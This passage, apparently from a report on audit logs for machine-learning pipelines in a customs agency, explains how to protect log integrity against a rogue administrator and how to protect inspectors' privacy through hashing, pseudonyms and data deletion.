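An append-only log is only as reliable as the computer it runs on. An administrator who controls the whole system could change an inspection result, recalculate every later hash and replace the root. If the same person issues the signing certificates, they could also sign the altered record in the inspector's name.

The usual answer is to keep a copy of the root somewhere the administrator cannot reach. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) proposes publishing it on a blockchain, a shared log that many computers maintain. A simpler option for a customs service could be to send the root every hour to the finance ministry and an outside audit office. If the two offices compare what they receive, they would also notice if the administrator showed them different histories.

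The administrator could still alter a record before the next root is sent, which is a reason to send roots often. A missing root should trigger an immediate inquiry, as the missing messages at Toamasina should have.

### Privacy and security for staff

A log of who inspected what, when and on which device is also a detailed record of how employees spend their day. Managers could use it to punish slow officers or to find out who complained about management. If smugglers obtained it, they could see which officers handle their goods and whom to bribe or threaten.

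Publishing only the root avoids most of this exposure, because the raw logs stay inside the agency, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* points out. But a single record's hash can still reveal its label. If the hash covers only a declaration number and a label, anyone who knows the number can calculate the hashes for "fraud" and "no fraud" and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

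The agency can also replace officers' names with codes in the training data and let only the audit unit link codes to names. This protects staff less in a small office. Toamasina had about 16 inspectors, so a colleague with the duty roster could probably match the codes to names. The agency should therefore also log every search of the records and tell staff which people may search them and for what purpose.

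An append-only log can also conflict with rules that require an agency to delete personal data after a certain time. The agency can keep the personal details in a separate database and put only their hashes in the log. At the deadline, it deletes the details and the secret random numbers used in hashing but leaves the hashes. The log remains intact, but nobody can use it to check what the deleted records contained. The agency therefore has to set the deletion date late enough for investigators to finish their work.
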